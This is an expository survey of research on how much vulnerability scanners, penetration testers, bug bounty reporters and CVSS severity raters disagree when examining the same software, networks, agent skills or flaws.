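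Filtering can greatly change how many vulnerabilities a scanner reports. Containers run on the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so flaws in the kernel don't affect the container itself. But many images include some of the kernel's header files, and *SBOMproof* (2025) found that these led several scanners to report large numbers of kernel vulnerabilities. Trivy and Anchore also repeated a vulnerability for every package built from the same source.

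Scanners may also classify the entries they report differently. In the study of 48 images, DepScan reported about 50% more entries than Trivy, but it marked only 2,762 as "affected", meaning active and unpatched, compared with Trivy's 9,491. Which scanner appears to find more problems therefore depends on whether a buyer counts all entries or only the "affected" ones.

### Test cases with known answers

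Comparing scanners on real software shows that they disagree, but usually not why. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SVS-TEST, in which the researchers wrote 16 small component lists with known answers and ran seven scanners on them. The lists differ in small details, so an unexpected result points to the detail that caused it.

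One list identified a vulnerable component only by its CPE name. Dependency-Track reported the vulnerability, Snyk warned that it had not checked the component, and the other five scanners gave no usable warning. FOSSA, one of those five, displayed the component on screen without checking it. Another list left the version out of the purl, which the standard allows. Bomber, FOSSA and Vulert reported the vulnerability, but Dependency-Track and Snyk did not.

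When a component's version is missing, a scanner can assume that the component is vulnerable, which risks a false positive, or skip it, which risks a false negative. The purl standard defines how to write a package name but not how to match one, so each developer has to choose. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, but developers are at fault if they don't tell users which one they made.

Of the 112 combinations of scanner and list, 53 ended in what Rosso and colleagues call a silent failure, with neither the expected result nor a usable warning. Only 8 produced a usable warning. These rates would be lower on ordinary lists, since the researchers deliberately chose awkward cases. But such cases do occur in practice. A public collection of about 78,000 component lists contains 22,320 purls without a version.

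The test cases also exposed a bug in Grype that was part of the reason it missed the vulnerability in the CPE list. Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. Tests like these can make scanners' results more consistent when one scanner is wrong, but someone would first have to decide on the right answer where the standard doesn't specify one.

### The component list or the database

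Churakova and colleagues tested whether differences in component lists caused the disagreement by giving five scanners the same list. Agreement between Trivy and Grype fell from 0.694 to about 0.10 with a shared list from either tool, though it should have risen if differing lists were the cause. They repeated the test with lists from two other tools, and no pair of scanners ever had an overlap above 0.44. They concluded that the quality of the component list does not explain the inconsistency.

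That conclusion is right in that a common list is not enough to make scanners agree. But the experiment may also have introduced a new source of disagreement, because scanners need different fields in a list and can silently skip components that lack them. When Trivy scanned an image directly, its results had an overlap of only 0.55 with its results from scanning its own list of that image's components. For Grype, the overlap was 0.59. So the way a scanner reads a list probably matters, even if the list is accurate.

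The strongest explanation that Churakova and colleagues found was which databases the scanners used. Pairs of scanners that shared more databases produced more similar reports, with a correlation of 0.88. However, the researchers compared only the database names in each tool's documentation, not the databases' contents, and a correlation across a few tools can't separate the effect of databases from that of other similarities in design.

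The lock-file study is some evidence that databases matter less in other settings. Zhou and colleagues scanned their repositories with Grype and Trivy, which use different databases, and found near-perfect agreement. Grype reported 5,615 vulnerabilities and Trivy 5,555, though the totals for Python were further apart, at 148 and 109.

Despite this agreement, Zhou and colleagues confirmed only 9 of the 113 reported vulnerabilities they checked by hand, in 16 repositories. In most of the other cases, the project contained the vulnerable component but never used the vulnerable part of it. One Ruby project, for example, accounted for ten reports about a library whose vulnerable modules it never loaded. Such reports are false positives if a scanner is meant to identify flaws an attacker could use, but not if it is only meant to identify which vulnerable components are present.

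### Three scanners across Docker Hub

The largest comparison so far is *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026). It compares Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner on the 52,895 images that people most often download or build on. The three scanners reported 80.7 million distinct findings, counting each combination of image, package and vulnerability once. Of these findings, 66.8% were reported by only one scanner and 2.7% by all three. The scanner with the most findings reported 66.9% of the total.

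Trivy and Grype were again the closest pair, with 22.2 million findings in common. The published totals imply an overlap of 0.29 to 0.41, well below the 0.694 that Churakova and colleagues measured on 48 images. Kapelinski and colleagues review an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, which found overlaps of 0.59 to 0.80 among four scanners on 44 images. The overlap between two scanners on one set of images therefore doesn't reliably predict their overlap on another.

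Part of the disagreement on Docker Hub arose because Trivy failed on about 20% of the images. Most of these failures happened when parallel scans competed for the same temporary files, but they can't explain most of the disagreement. If the failed images were typical, a fully working Trivy would have raised the share that all three scanners reported only from 2.7% to about 3.4%.

Different names for the same vulnerability may explain more of the disagreement. Kapelinski and colleagues grouped findings by vulnerability and package, but they do not describe merging different identifiers for one flaw. Without such merging, OSV-Scanner seems especially likely to look inconsistent with other scanners, since only 52% of its entries in the study of 48 images used CVE identifiers. The 66.8% figure therefore probably overstates how often only one scanner detected a flaw.

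### What shared identifiers fix

Some vulnerability databases use their own identifiers instead of CVE numbers. A flaw in Jinja, a Python library for generating web pages, is listed as CVE-2024-56326 in the US National Vulnerability Database, as GHSA-q2x7-8rv6-6q7h in GitHub's advisory database, and under a third identifier in Snyk's database. Three scanners could all find this flaw but report it under different identifiers, making it look like three separate flaws.

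Churakova and colleagues measured how much this matters by recalculating the overlaps using only CVE identifiers, and then using only GitHub's. The table shows some of the pairs.

| Pair of scanners | All identifiers | CVE only | GitHub only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy and Grype | 0.694 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Trivy and Scout | 0.329 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Trivy and DepScan | 0.160 | 0.163 | 0.35 |
| Trivy and OSV | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.54 |
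| OSV and Vexy | 0.095 | 0.18 | 0 |

Restricting the comparison to CVE identifiers increased agreement between Trivy and Grype but barely changed it for most pairs. At least 93% of the entries from every scanner except OSV already had CVE numbers, so the restriction could make little difference. Most of the disagreement was between tools that used the same numbering.

The figures in the GitHub column are more erratic, partly because they cover few entries. The overlap between Trivy and Grype falls to 0.04 there, perhaps because Grype lists some flaws under GitHub's identifiers that Trivy lists under CVE numbers. If so, the CVE-only figures understate how much the scanners would overlap under a shared scheme, because the researchers discarded entries with other identifiers instead of translating them. Translating them all might raise the overlap between Trivy and Grype above 0.76. It could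 raise the overlap between Trivy and DepScan much less, because almost all of their entries are already CVEs.

A shared identifier for vulnerabilities removes disagreements that arise only because scanners use different names for the same vulnerability. Scanners can still differ over which components are present, what those components are called, which versions an advisory covers and which entries to leave out.

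### Scanners of AI-agent skills

AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, can load add-ons called skills. A skill consists mainly of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Public registries scan skills for malicious or risky behaviour, but the scanners have no equivalent of the CVE catalogue, so they rely much more on their own rules and judgments.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from the ClawHub registry. VirusTotal runs bundled files through about 70 antivirus engines. A static analyser searches for dangerous code patterns and exposed passwords. SkillSpector uses a language model to check whether the instructions give an agent too much authority or fail to disclose what the skill does. Cohen's kappa was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners, so agreement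 was barely better than chance. The highest overlap for any pair was 0.104, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

These figures partly reflect how many skills each scanner flags. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the static analyser 4,434. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static analyser did, but even if it had flagged all of them, their overlap would have been only 0.13 and their kappa 0.14. VirusTotal and the static analyser flagged similar numbers of skills, so their disagreement is more striking. They flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 343 expected by chance.

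These tools inspect different things, so there is little reason to expect them to agree, and low agreement doesn't mean that either is faulty. A skill that openly reads a user's email may contain no malware but still give an agent a lot of power. Another may have harmless instructions but include a script that steals passwords. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. For skills that the registry judged merely suspicious, the figures were 13% and 75%. The registry's verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so they can't be used to tell which scanner was right, but the pattern fits what each one inspects.

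Koc and colleagues say the disagreement does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners, but *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Two experienced annotators judged 180 skills from the same registry without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills they thought needed review, the scanner based on a language model flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the static analyser 22%. The annotators also thought that about 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged needed review.

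The scanners therefore leave gaps even when used together, and low overlap alone does not show that they complement each other well. However, the annotators' standard was broad and included privacy and financial concerns that an antivirus engine isn't built to find. The researchers also drew the 180 skills from the 276 whose exact files they could recover, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry.

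Scanners can differ widely even on the same task. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested whether scanners could separate 80 malicious skills from 60 benign ones. Cisco's Skill Scanner and the pattern-matching tool YARA each caught 73 of the malicious skills, but Cisco's tool also flagged 33 of the benign ones and YARA flagged 49. OSS-Detect-Backdoor flagged only 17 benign skills but caught 26 malicious ones. Some of this difference comes from the tools' different thresholds for raising an alarm.

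Agreement between skill scanners is also weak evidence that a skill is dangerous. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. For 2,887 cases that two of the scanners had both flagged, the researchers used a language model to compare the skill with the software project it came from. Only 15 still looked suspicious. Two reviewers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all benign. Most of the shared alarms were probably false, though some of the cleared skills may still be dangerous, because an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

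## Human testers given the same target

When two scanners disagree, researchers can usually find the rule, database or setting responsible. Disagreements between human testers are harder to explain because testers decide what to look at as they go and rarely record why. The best evidence of how much their results differ is an experiment with ten professionals.

### Ten professionals on one network

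*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, published in December 2025, describes a study in which researchers recruited ten security professionals to test the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines across 12 subnets. Each tester received a flat $2,000, the same written instructions, a student-level account and an identical virtual machine running Kali Linux, which includes common hacking tools. The researchers asked for at least 10 hours of work. They told the testers to work as they would for any client, prioritize serious vulnerabilities, and use their own judgement about what was worth their time.

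The testers submitted 71 findings. The researchers rejected one as invalid and another because the same tester had already reported it, which left 69. These covered 49 distinct vulnerabilities, so an average of 1.4 testers found each one. Individual testers had between 3 and 13 valid findings.

Two vulnerabilities account for most of the agreement. Eight testers found that they could take control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer remotely, because it did not ask for a password. Six found that a Dell server's management interface still accepted the factory username and password. The other 47 vulnerabilities had 55 findings between them, or about 1.2 each, so at least 39 must have been found by only one tester. The researchers describe these findings as "highly dispersed".

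Two testers picked at random would together have reported 12 or 13 distinct findings, with about one in common. Their overlap of roughly 0.1 compares with 0.33 for the web scanners on their default settings in the WackoPicko experiment. The comparison is a little unfair to the human testers because WackoPicko was one small website.

Two of the testers had 13 valid findings each, more than anyone else. Judging by the titles, none of their findings overlapped, so together they reported 26 of the 49 vulnerabilities. One of them also had the experiment's highest overall score, which took account of severity and technical difficulty, but did not report the TinyPilot flaw that eight others found.

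On average, each of the ten testers found 14% of the pooled vulnerabilities, including about four that nobody else found. A similar eleventh tester would therefore probably have added nearly as many new ones.

The average tester's true recall is below 14%, because the researchers know of at least one vulnerability that all ten missed. An older Dell server had the same weakness that six testers found elsewhere, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load the page, and the human testers gave up. Two AI agents that the researchers ran on the same network got in with a command-line program, which they could set to ignore the problem.

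### How much the size of the network explains

Ten hours for 8,000 hosts is 4.5 seconds per host, so no tester could examine the whole network by hand. Each had to choose a small part of it, and even equally skilled testers would find few of the same vulnerabilities if they chose different parts.

The time was also short by commercial standards. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 security professionals, mostly in Central Europe, and they give the usual effort as 5 to 10 days for a penetration test and 7 to 10 for a test of an internal network. The testers at the university were still submitting vulnerabilities late in their time, which suggests that they would have found more if they had had longer.

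Technical difficulty explains much less. The researchers rated how hard each of the 69 valid findings was to detect, from 1 to 10. Forty-two scored 1 or 2, meaning that a vulnerability scanner could detect the problem or that it was part of the system's documented behaviour. Only one scored above 4. Most of the testers could presumably have found most of what the others found if they had looked in the same places. One tester came across a vulnerable directory server, made a note to investigate it later and never went back, while several others reported it.

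Size and time can't explain everything. The TinyPilot and Dell flaws were both critical and fairly easy to detect, but two testers missed the first and four missed the second. Working longer doesn't seem to have helped much, since testers' active time at the keyboard did not correlate with their success.

Skill probably made some difference to how many vulnerabilities a tester found. The four testers who rated their overall hacking skill at 8 out of 10 averaged almost 10 valid findings, while the other six, who rated themselves 6 or 7, averaged 5. With ten people and self-assessed skill, this difference could easily be chance. Self-rated skill is also a poor guide to which vulnerabilities a tester will find, as the two testers with 13 findings and none in common both rated themselves 8.

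The spread most likely came mainly from differences in where the testers looked. If so, their findings would overlap more on a smaller network or with two weeks to test, though the experiment can't show by how much. The researchers acknowledge the short time and small sample, and note that the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through some actions they would normally have blocked.

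### Small targets with known flaws

Reviewers can miss known vulnerabilities even in a small program. In an experiment cited by *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), 30 hired developers each reviewed the source code of the same small web application, and none found all seven of its known vulnerabilities. These were of three common types: cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery and database injection.

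More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers seem to have differed partly in how sure they needed to be before reporting something. This mattered little among the ten professionals, who had only one finding rejected as invalid.

*Defying the Odds* (2024) asked 35 developers to review smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. None of them found all the vulnerabilities. Four identified one type of flaw, and two identified another.

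These rates show how many reviewers it would take to find a flaw reliably. If each reviewer has a chance p of finding it and they work independently, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the flaw that four of the 35 developers found, p is about 0.11, and it would take 25 reviewers to reach a 95% chance of finding it. For the flaw that only two found, it would take 51. Two testers would be enough for the TinyPilot flaw, where p was 0.8. The number of testers a buyer needs therefore depends heavily on which kind of vulnerability worries them, and the formula underestimates that number if reviewers tend to miss the same things. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* reports that the need for several reviewers can make manual review too expensive to be practical.

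A reviewer may miss a flaw through inattention or because they would not recognise it. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) gives some idea of how common each is. The researchers asked developers to review a code change, then told those who had missed the vulnerability that there was one and had them look again. Of the 28 who had missed a database injection, 13 now found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed a flaw with no well-known attack. Inattention therefore explains many of the misses on the injection flaw, but most of those who missed the less familiar one could not see it even when they knew there was something to find.

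All of these reviewers read code rather than attacking a running system, and few were security specialists. Specialists competing for money do better but still miss many vulnerabilities. *Shuttle* (2026) describes a public contest, which ended in November 2026, where 896 researchers submitted vulnerabilities in one smart-contract project for shares of a $50,000 prize. The organisers rated 72 vulnerabilities as medium or high severity. An AI workflow entered by the paper's researchers found 34 of them, the second-highest number in the contest. It also found six of the eight high-severity vulnerabilities, and no other entrant found more. The list of 72 presumably came from the entrants' own submissions and so would omit any vulnerability they all missed, which means these shares are, if anything, too high.

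### What testers bring with them

The interviews suggest why equally capable people look in different places. Testers told Happe and Cito that intuition guided much of their exploratory work. Web testers combined this work with checklists. Asked where their intuition came from, testers often named particular experiences. One looked for the mistakes they had made as a C and C++ programmer. Another said they search for vulnerabilities "that I have seen and exploited before". Others drew on hacking competitions or a flaw they had recently read about.

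Testers also had firm opinions about technology. Several saw PHP as a sign that an application would have defects, and some thought file uploads were almost impossible to build securely. Two testers with different opinions would start in different parts of the same application, and in a short test each might never reach the part where the other began.

Happe and Cito point out that such habits can reinforce themselves. Testers who always look at file uploads will find flaws there, which seems to confirm that they are looking in the right place. They get no comparable feedback about the parts of a system they ignore. This may be one reason experience did not reliably improve results among the 30 developers.

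In a code review experiment reported in *Less is More* (2022), 33 developers reviewed code without instructions to look for security problems. Only one noticed that the code wrote sensitive information to a log. That developer worked at a bank and explained that the company sent its staff warning emails about this problem.

Expectations affect how testers interpret what they see, as well as where they look. Happe and Cito's interviewees said that most of the effort in a web test goes into checking whether one user can access another user's data. If the client has not documented who may see what, testers infer the rules from probing the application and from experience, so two testers may assume different policies.

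Some of the disagreement between scanners carries over to the people who use them. Usually no single tool covers everything, so many of the interviewees run several for the same task and merge the results by hand. But each tool takes time to set up, which may not be worthwhile in a short engagement.

The purpose of a test further narrows what testers look for. One interviewee said that nobody hunts for previously unknown flaws when testing Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers on a network. Testers instead look for known weaknesses and bad settings, however much time they have.

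Whether testers work inside or outside an organization may also affect what they find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared reports from internal staff and outsiders on two web browsers and found that the groups reported significantly different types of vulnerabilities. It also cites a survey by Votipka and colleagues of 25 internal testers and outside bug hunters, which found key differences in how the two groups look for vulnerabilities and learn their skills.

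Interviews and surveys record what testers believe about their own work, and Happe and Cito did not measure whether testers' habits predicted what they found. Some experimental evidence suggests that small cues can redirect a search. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 61 people who had passed a skills test attacked a simulated business network of 38 machines over two days. For 41 of them, the researchers planted cues such as decoy files and fake administrator accounts. These participants aimed a smaller share of their commands at machines on the real attack path than the 20 who saw no cues, and got less far into the network.

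The difference in how far the two groups got was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0495), and they took part in different months. Beltz and colleagues also measured progress towards a goal, so the experiment does not show that the groups would have reported different vulnerabilities. But real networks contain many old files and oddly named accounts that nobody planted, and which of these a tester happens to notice first may affect the rest of the test.

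### Separate teams on the same voting machines

In 2007, Ohio had several teams examine the three electronic voting systems that its counties used. *Project EVEREST*, the secretary of state's report (Brunner, 2007), says the review used "parallel independent testing" so that different perspectives could be compared for consistency. The security firm MicroSolved attacked all three systems without access to their source code. Three university teams divided the systems among themselves and worked with both the source code and the machines.

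MicroSolved and the university teams both found serious flaws in every system, so they agreed on the state's most important question, whether it could trust the machines. The ten professionals at the university would also have agreed that their target was insecure, since each found at least one critical vulnerability that gave administrator-level access or similar control. Testers can agree that a badly protected system is insecure much more easily than they can agree on a list of its flaws. If a system has only one or two serious vulnerabilities, even the overall verdict could depend on who tested it.

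Brunner presents the results from MicroSolved and the universities in separate chapters, and their agreement on the verdict does not show how many of the same vulnerabilities they found. The overlap would be hard to interpret in any case, because only one side had the source code.

Better evidence of how much earlier reviewers had missed comes from a Pennsylvania State University team that examined the Premier and Hart voting systems after researchers in other states had studied them. Butler, Enck and colleagues report in *Systemic Issues in the Hart InterCivic and Premier Voting Systems* that in nine weeks the team doubled the number of publicly known vulnerabilities in the Premier system and found more than 25 new ones in the Hart system. The team was still finding vulnerabilities at an increasing rate when the study ended.

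Part of the increase came from Premier components that no earlier study had evaluated, including an electronic poll book and a security program for the central server. The team also began by reading the previous studies and confirming the flaws in them, so it knew what kinds of problems to expect. The new findings show that the earlier reviews were far from complete, but they do not measure how often two independent teams agree.

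One of the team's discoveries fits what testers told Happe and Cito about looking for flaws they had seen before. The poll book would install new software from any memory card without checking its source. Butler and colleagues describe this flaw as an exact mirror of one that Harri Hursti, a member of the team, had earlier reported in a Premier voting machine.

In another case, whether two teams found the same vulnerability depends on how much detail a report must give for something to count as a finding. The Ohio team found that an attacker could copy the data from a Hart memory card and put it back later, erasing every vote cast in between. An earlier report from California had briefly alluded to this attack without giving specifics.

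Confirming a reported flaw seems to be far more reproducible than discovering one. The Pennsylvania State team reported a vulnerability only after a member who had not helped discover it confirmed it independently. The written description had to contain enough information for someone else to repeat the work. Where earlier studies had kept such details private, the team sometimes spent many hours tracking down one minor piece of information. A buyer who asks a second firm to confirm the first firm's findings can therefore expect much more agreement than one who asks it to start from scratch.

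### Commercial firms

There seems to be no published experiment measuring how many findings several commercial firms have in common when they test the same system under the same terms. Geer proposed a similar experiment in 2015. The Ohio review came closest in practice, but only one of its security teams was a commercial firm.

Practitioners say that firms' results differ. In *Apples, Pears, and Oranges*, Bos (2025) writes that buyers can receive wildly different quotes for supposedly the same test. According to Bos, some firms mostly confirm what a scanner has reported, some refuse to exploit the flaws they find, and others stop once they have broken into a single machine. Any of these practices would change which vulnerabilities a firm reports. However, Bos works for a testing firm, TrustedSec, argues that buyers should choose it over such competitors, and provides no measurements. In a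 larger interview study, Knowles and colleagues also heard many complaints about uneven quality, from people with less commercial interest in making them.

The results from individual testers probably also apply to firms. Happe and Cito report that a typical penetration test has a team of one or two people, so a firm's report may largely reflect the habits of the employees assigned to it. If so, two tests by the same firm could differ nearly as much as tests by two different firms. A firm can reduce this variation with shared tools, templates and internal review, but nobody appears to have measured how much these help.

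Ordinary repeat tests can't measure how consistently testers find the same vulnerabilities, because the client will have fixed some of them and changed other parts of the system between tests. A returning tester also has a head start. One of Happe and Cito's interviewees said that with a repeat customer you already know "what their problems are".

### Duplicate reports in bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in a product. Many people search the same software without coordinating, and the organisation running the bounty records when two of them report the same flaw. Bounties produce far more data on independent discovery than any experiment, but the conditions are much less controlled.

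Atefi and colleagues collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. The reports came from outsiders and internal staff. After removing repeat reports of a flaw by the same person, they counted 3,905 duplicates for Chromium (15% of all reports) and 1,262 for Firefox (21%). The share of vulnerabilities with duplicates was lower, because some had several. The table shows that share for stable releases, which the public uses, and development releases, which mostly testers and bug hunters use.

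| Release | Vulnerabilities reported again | Outside reporters | Mean days to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.6% | 1,297 | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 4.3% | 198 | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.3% | 413 | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 12.4% | 285 | 103 |

Around nine in ten vulnerabilities therefore had only one reporter. An earlier study by Ozment, which Atefi and colleagues cite, found a similar rediscovery rate of 7.7% in Microsoft's security bulletins, based on just 14 rediscovered vulnerabilities. These figures are evidence against the security writer Bruce Schneier's conjecture that when one person finds a vulnerability, another person probably soon will or recently has.

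But they are not strong evidence against it, because a patch usually ends the chance of rediscovery. In both browsers, the kind of release that took longer to patch also had more rediscoveries. If every vulnerability had gone unpatched for years, many more might have been found twice.

A rediscovery rate of about 10% also doesn't imply an overlap of 0.1 between two testers. Nobody knows how many of the hunters examined the relevant part of the browser, or for how long. Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so hunters have a reason to search where they think others haven't. That should make duplicates rarer than among testers who were each told to cover the whole product.

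The rate also depends on what a programme treats as the same flaw. The bounty platform Intigriti counts two reports as duplicates if fixing the first would also have fixed the second (quoted in Barlow, 2025, *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions*). Elder and colleagues applied a similar rule.

AI may be making duplicate rates harder to interpret. The security company Sophos, which runs its own bounty, writes in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that duplicates, false positives and out-of-scope reports have always taken work to filter out, and that AI has made the problem dramatically worse. This is one company's account, and it does not separate duplicates from the other unwanted reports. But if hunters increasingly rely on the same few AI models, matching reports will be weaker evidence that two people found a flaw independently.

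## Ratings of how severe a vulnerability is

Two testers can find the same vulnerability but rate it differently, one as High and the other as Medium. Buyers tend to fix vulnerabilities rated High first, and some rules depend on the rating. For example, merchants that accept payment cards must not leave vulnerabilities above a set score in their systems.

The most widely used rating method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a written procedure for scoring a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. In rating experiments, everyone scores the same description of a known flaw using the same detailed procedure, so any disagreement can't come from where people searched or from using different rating methods.

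### How CVSS produces a score

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. Most of the experiments below used version 3, in which the rater chooses values for eight inputs.

| Input | What the rater decides | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, High |
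| Privileges required | How much access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High |
| User interaction | Whether another person must take part, for example by clicking a link | None, Required |
| Scope | Whether the attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (three inputs) | How much the attack exposes data, alters data or disrupts the service | None, Low, High |

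A formula turns each of the 2,592 possible combinations of inputs into a score. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) explains that FIRST's experts sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels and then fitted an equation to their judgments. When 12 of these experts compared 66 common combinations, the formula's scores differed by an average of only 0.13 points from the closest scores consistent with their combined opinion. Two raters who calculate correctly can get different scores only if they choose different inputs.

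The *Vulnerability Metrics* page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the severity bands as None for a score of 0, Low for 0.1 to 3.9, Medium for 4.0 to 6.9, High for 7.0 to 8.9, and Critical for 9.0 and above.

One changed input can move a flaw into another band. The course platform Open edX had a reflected cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run a script in the browser of anyone who clicks a malicious link. NVD rated it as a network attack with low complexity, no privileges, user interaction required, changed scope, low impact on confidentiality and integrity, and none on availability. The formula first multiplies four weights to measure how easy the attack is:

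8.22 × 0.85 (network) × 0.77 (low complexity) × 0.85 (no privileges) × 0.62 (interaction required) = 2.84

The impact inputs contribute 2.73. Because the scope is changed, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08, which gives about 6.01. CVSS rounds this up to 6.1, a Medium. If a rater decides that the attack needs no user interaction, the user interaction weight becomes 0.85 and the score rises to 7.2, a High. A rater who also thought the scope was unchanged would get 6.5, which is Medium again, so two raters can agree on the band while disagreeing about the inputs.

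### 196 raters and eight flaws

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience with the system. Each rated four of eight flaws from short descriptions. The flaws were of common types, but the researchers chose them partly because experts said raters argued about them, so the results probably overstate disagreement on an average flaw.

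The analysis focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, which depend less on knowledge of the particular software than the other inputs do. For the Open edX flaw above, 76% of raters said that the attack required user interaction, and about a quarter chose the value that could make it High. Agreement was lower on a stored cross-site scripting flaw, where the victim only has to visit the affected page. Only 58% chose "Required", although visiting the page counts as user interaction in FIRST's published examples.

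Raters also disagreed about how to classify attacks that use files from the internet. One flaw let an attacker take control through a malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat. About 60% of raters called this a local attack, as FIRST does, because the flaw is in a program that opens a file, while the other 40% called it a network attack. FIRST classifies a similar flaw in Google Chrome as a network attack, and 70% of raters agreed.

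Raters agreed least on scope. Wunder and colleagues analysed scope ratings for five flaws. For each flaw, about 60% of raters chose "Unchanged" and 40% chose "Changed", even though the official answer was "Changed" for the two cross-site scripting flaws and "Unchanged" for the other three. Finn's coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for random answers, was below 0.1 for all five.

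Some raters seem to decide how serious a flaw is first and then choose inputs that justify their opinion. One participant said they had arbitrarily selected a physical attack vector to force a Low score. Another thought a flaw had no real effect on confidentiality but did not want to enter "None", because the score would then have been 0.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, mixed with two they had not seen. They kept the same severity band in 67 of the 118 repeat ratings and changed it in 51 (43%). Of the changed ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the raters had not simply become stricter.

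Of the participants, 68% changed the band of at least one flaw. This is about the share expected if everyone were equally likely to change any given rating, since 1 − (67/118)² is also 68%. The inconsistency therefore does not seem to come from a few careless raters.

The inconsistency also comes from inputs other than the three that the researchers singled out. On the stored cross-site scripting flaw, 13 of 32 raters changed the severity band. But every combination of user interaction and scope gives a Medium score, between 4.6 and 6.4, if the other six inputs keep NVD's values. These raters must therefore have departed from NVD on other inputs too. Impact is probably one of them, because participants made 67 comments about lacking the context to judge it, compared with 9 about scope.

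An earlier experiment by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues cite, had 384 participants and used version 2 of CVSS. In that experiment, 38% of ratings differed in severity from NVD's. Participants in both experiments worked alone, but more than half of the 196 raters in the later one said that colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work.

### Official scores for the same vulnerability

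Official scores also differ. An entry in the public CVE catalogue often has one score from the organisation that issued the entry, such as the software's maker, and another from NVD. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared 43,997 entries that had both scores and found that the two conflicted in 26,931 (61%).

In some of these cases, a disagreement about a single input changes the band, as in the Open edX example. The security company Wordfence and NVD disagreed only about user interaction for CVE-2023-7063, but they put it in different bands. In other cases, the band stays the same despite several disagreements. The table shows ratings of CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in the container software runC, with the scores the formula gives. The raters agreed on the six inputs not shown.

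| Rater | Attack complexity | Privileges required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Analysts who built the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

All four scores are High. The analysts rated the privileges required as high because their attack needed administrator rights inside the container, a requirement that none of the official ratings reflected.

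Across the whole dataset, ratings conflicted mainly over impact, attack complexity and user interaction, and for some organisations also over privileges. Zhang and colleagues discussed the causes with NVD, six of the issuing organisations and seven other experts, then classified 12 example vulnerabilities. Vague descriptions contributed to the conflict in five of them, and information that only one side had also contributed in five.

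NVD's policy is to assume the worst when details are missing, so it gives a 10.0 to a vulnerability published with no details. A vendor that knows the attack is difficult will give a lower score, and both will have followed their rules. Both scores can also be right when they describe different installations. For example, some versions of Linux turn on protections by default that make a flaw harder to exploit.

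The worst-case policy should make NVD's scores higher when the two conflict. Zhang and colleagues, however, say vendors score about 1.2 points above NVD. In their regression, that figure compares vendors with other issuing organisations rather than with NVD. Adding the model's constant puts an ordinary vendor slightly below NVD.

One organisation can also rate apparently identical flaws differently. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft vulnerabilities that shared a description, a weakness type and a product. Microsoft's rating inputs differed within 75 of the groups, and NVD's differed within 62. Some of these differences may be justified, because organisations often write descriptions from templates that leave out what distinguishes one flaw from another.

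Reports that use different scoring systems are even harder to compare. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied CVSS and three other scoring systems to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found very low agreement among them. This is less surprising than disagreement within CVSS, because the systems measure different things. One of them, for example, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

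### AI raters

If everyone used the same AI model to rate vulnerabilities, differences between raters would matter less, but the model's own errors would affect everyone. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight language models on 240 bug bounty reports with vendor-validated CVSS ratings. The models overestimated severity far more often than they underestimated it, and they almost never recognised low-severity flaws as such.

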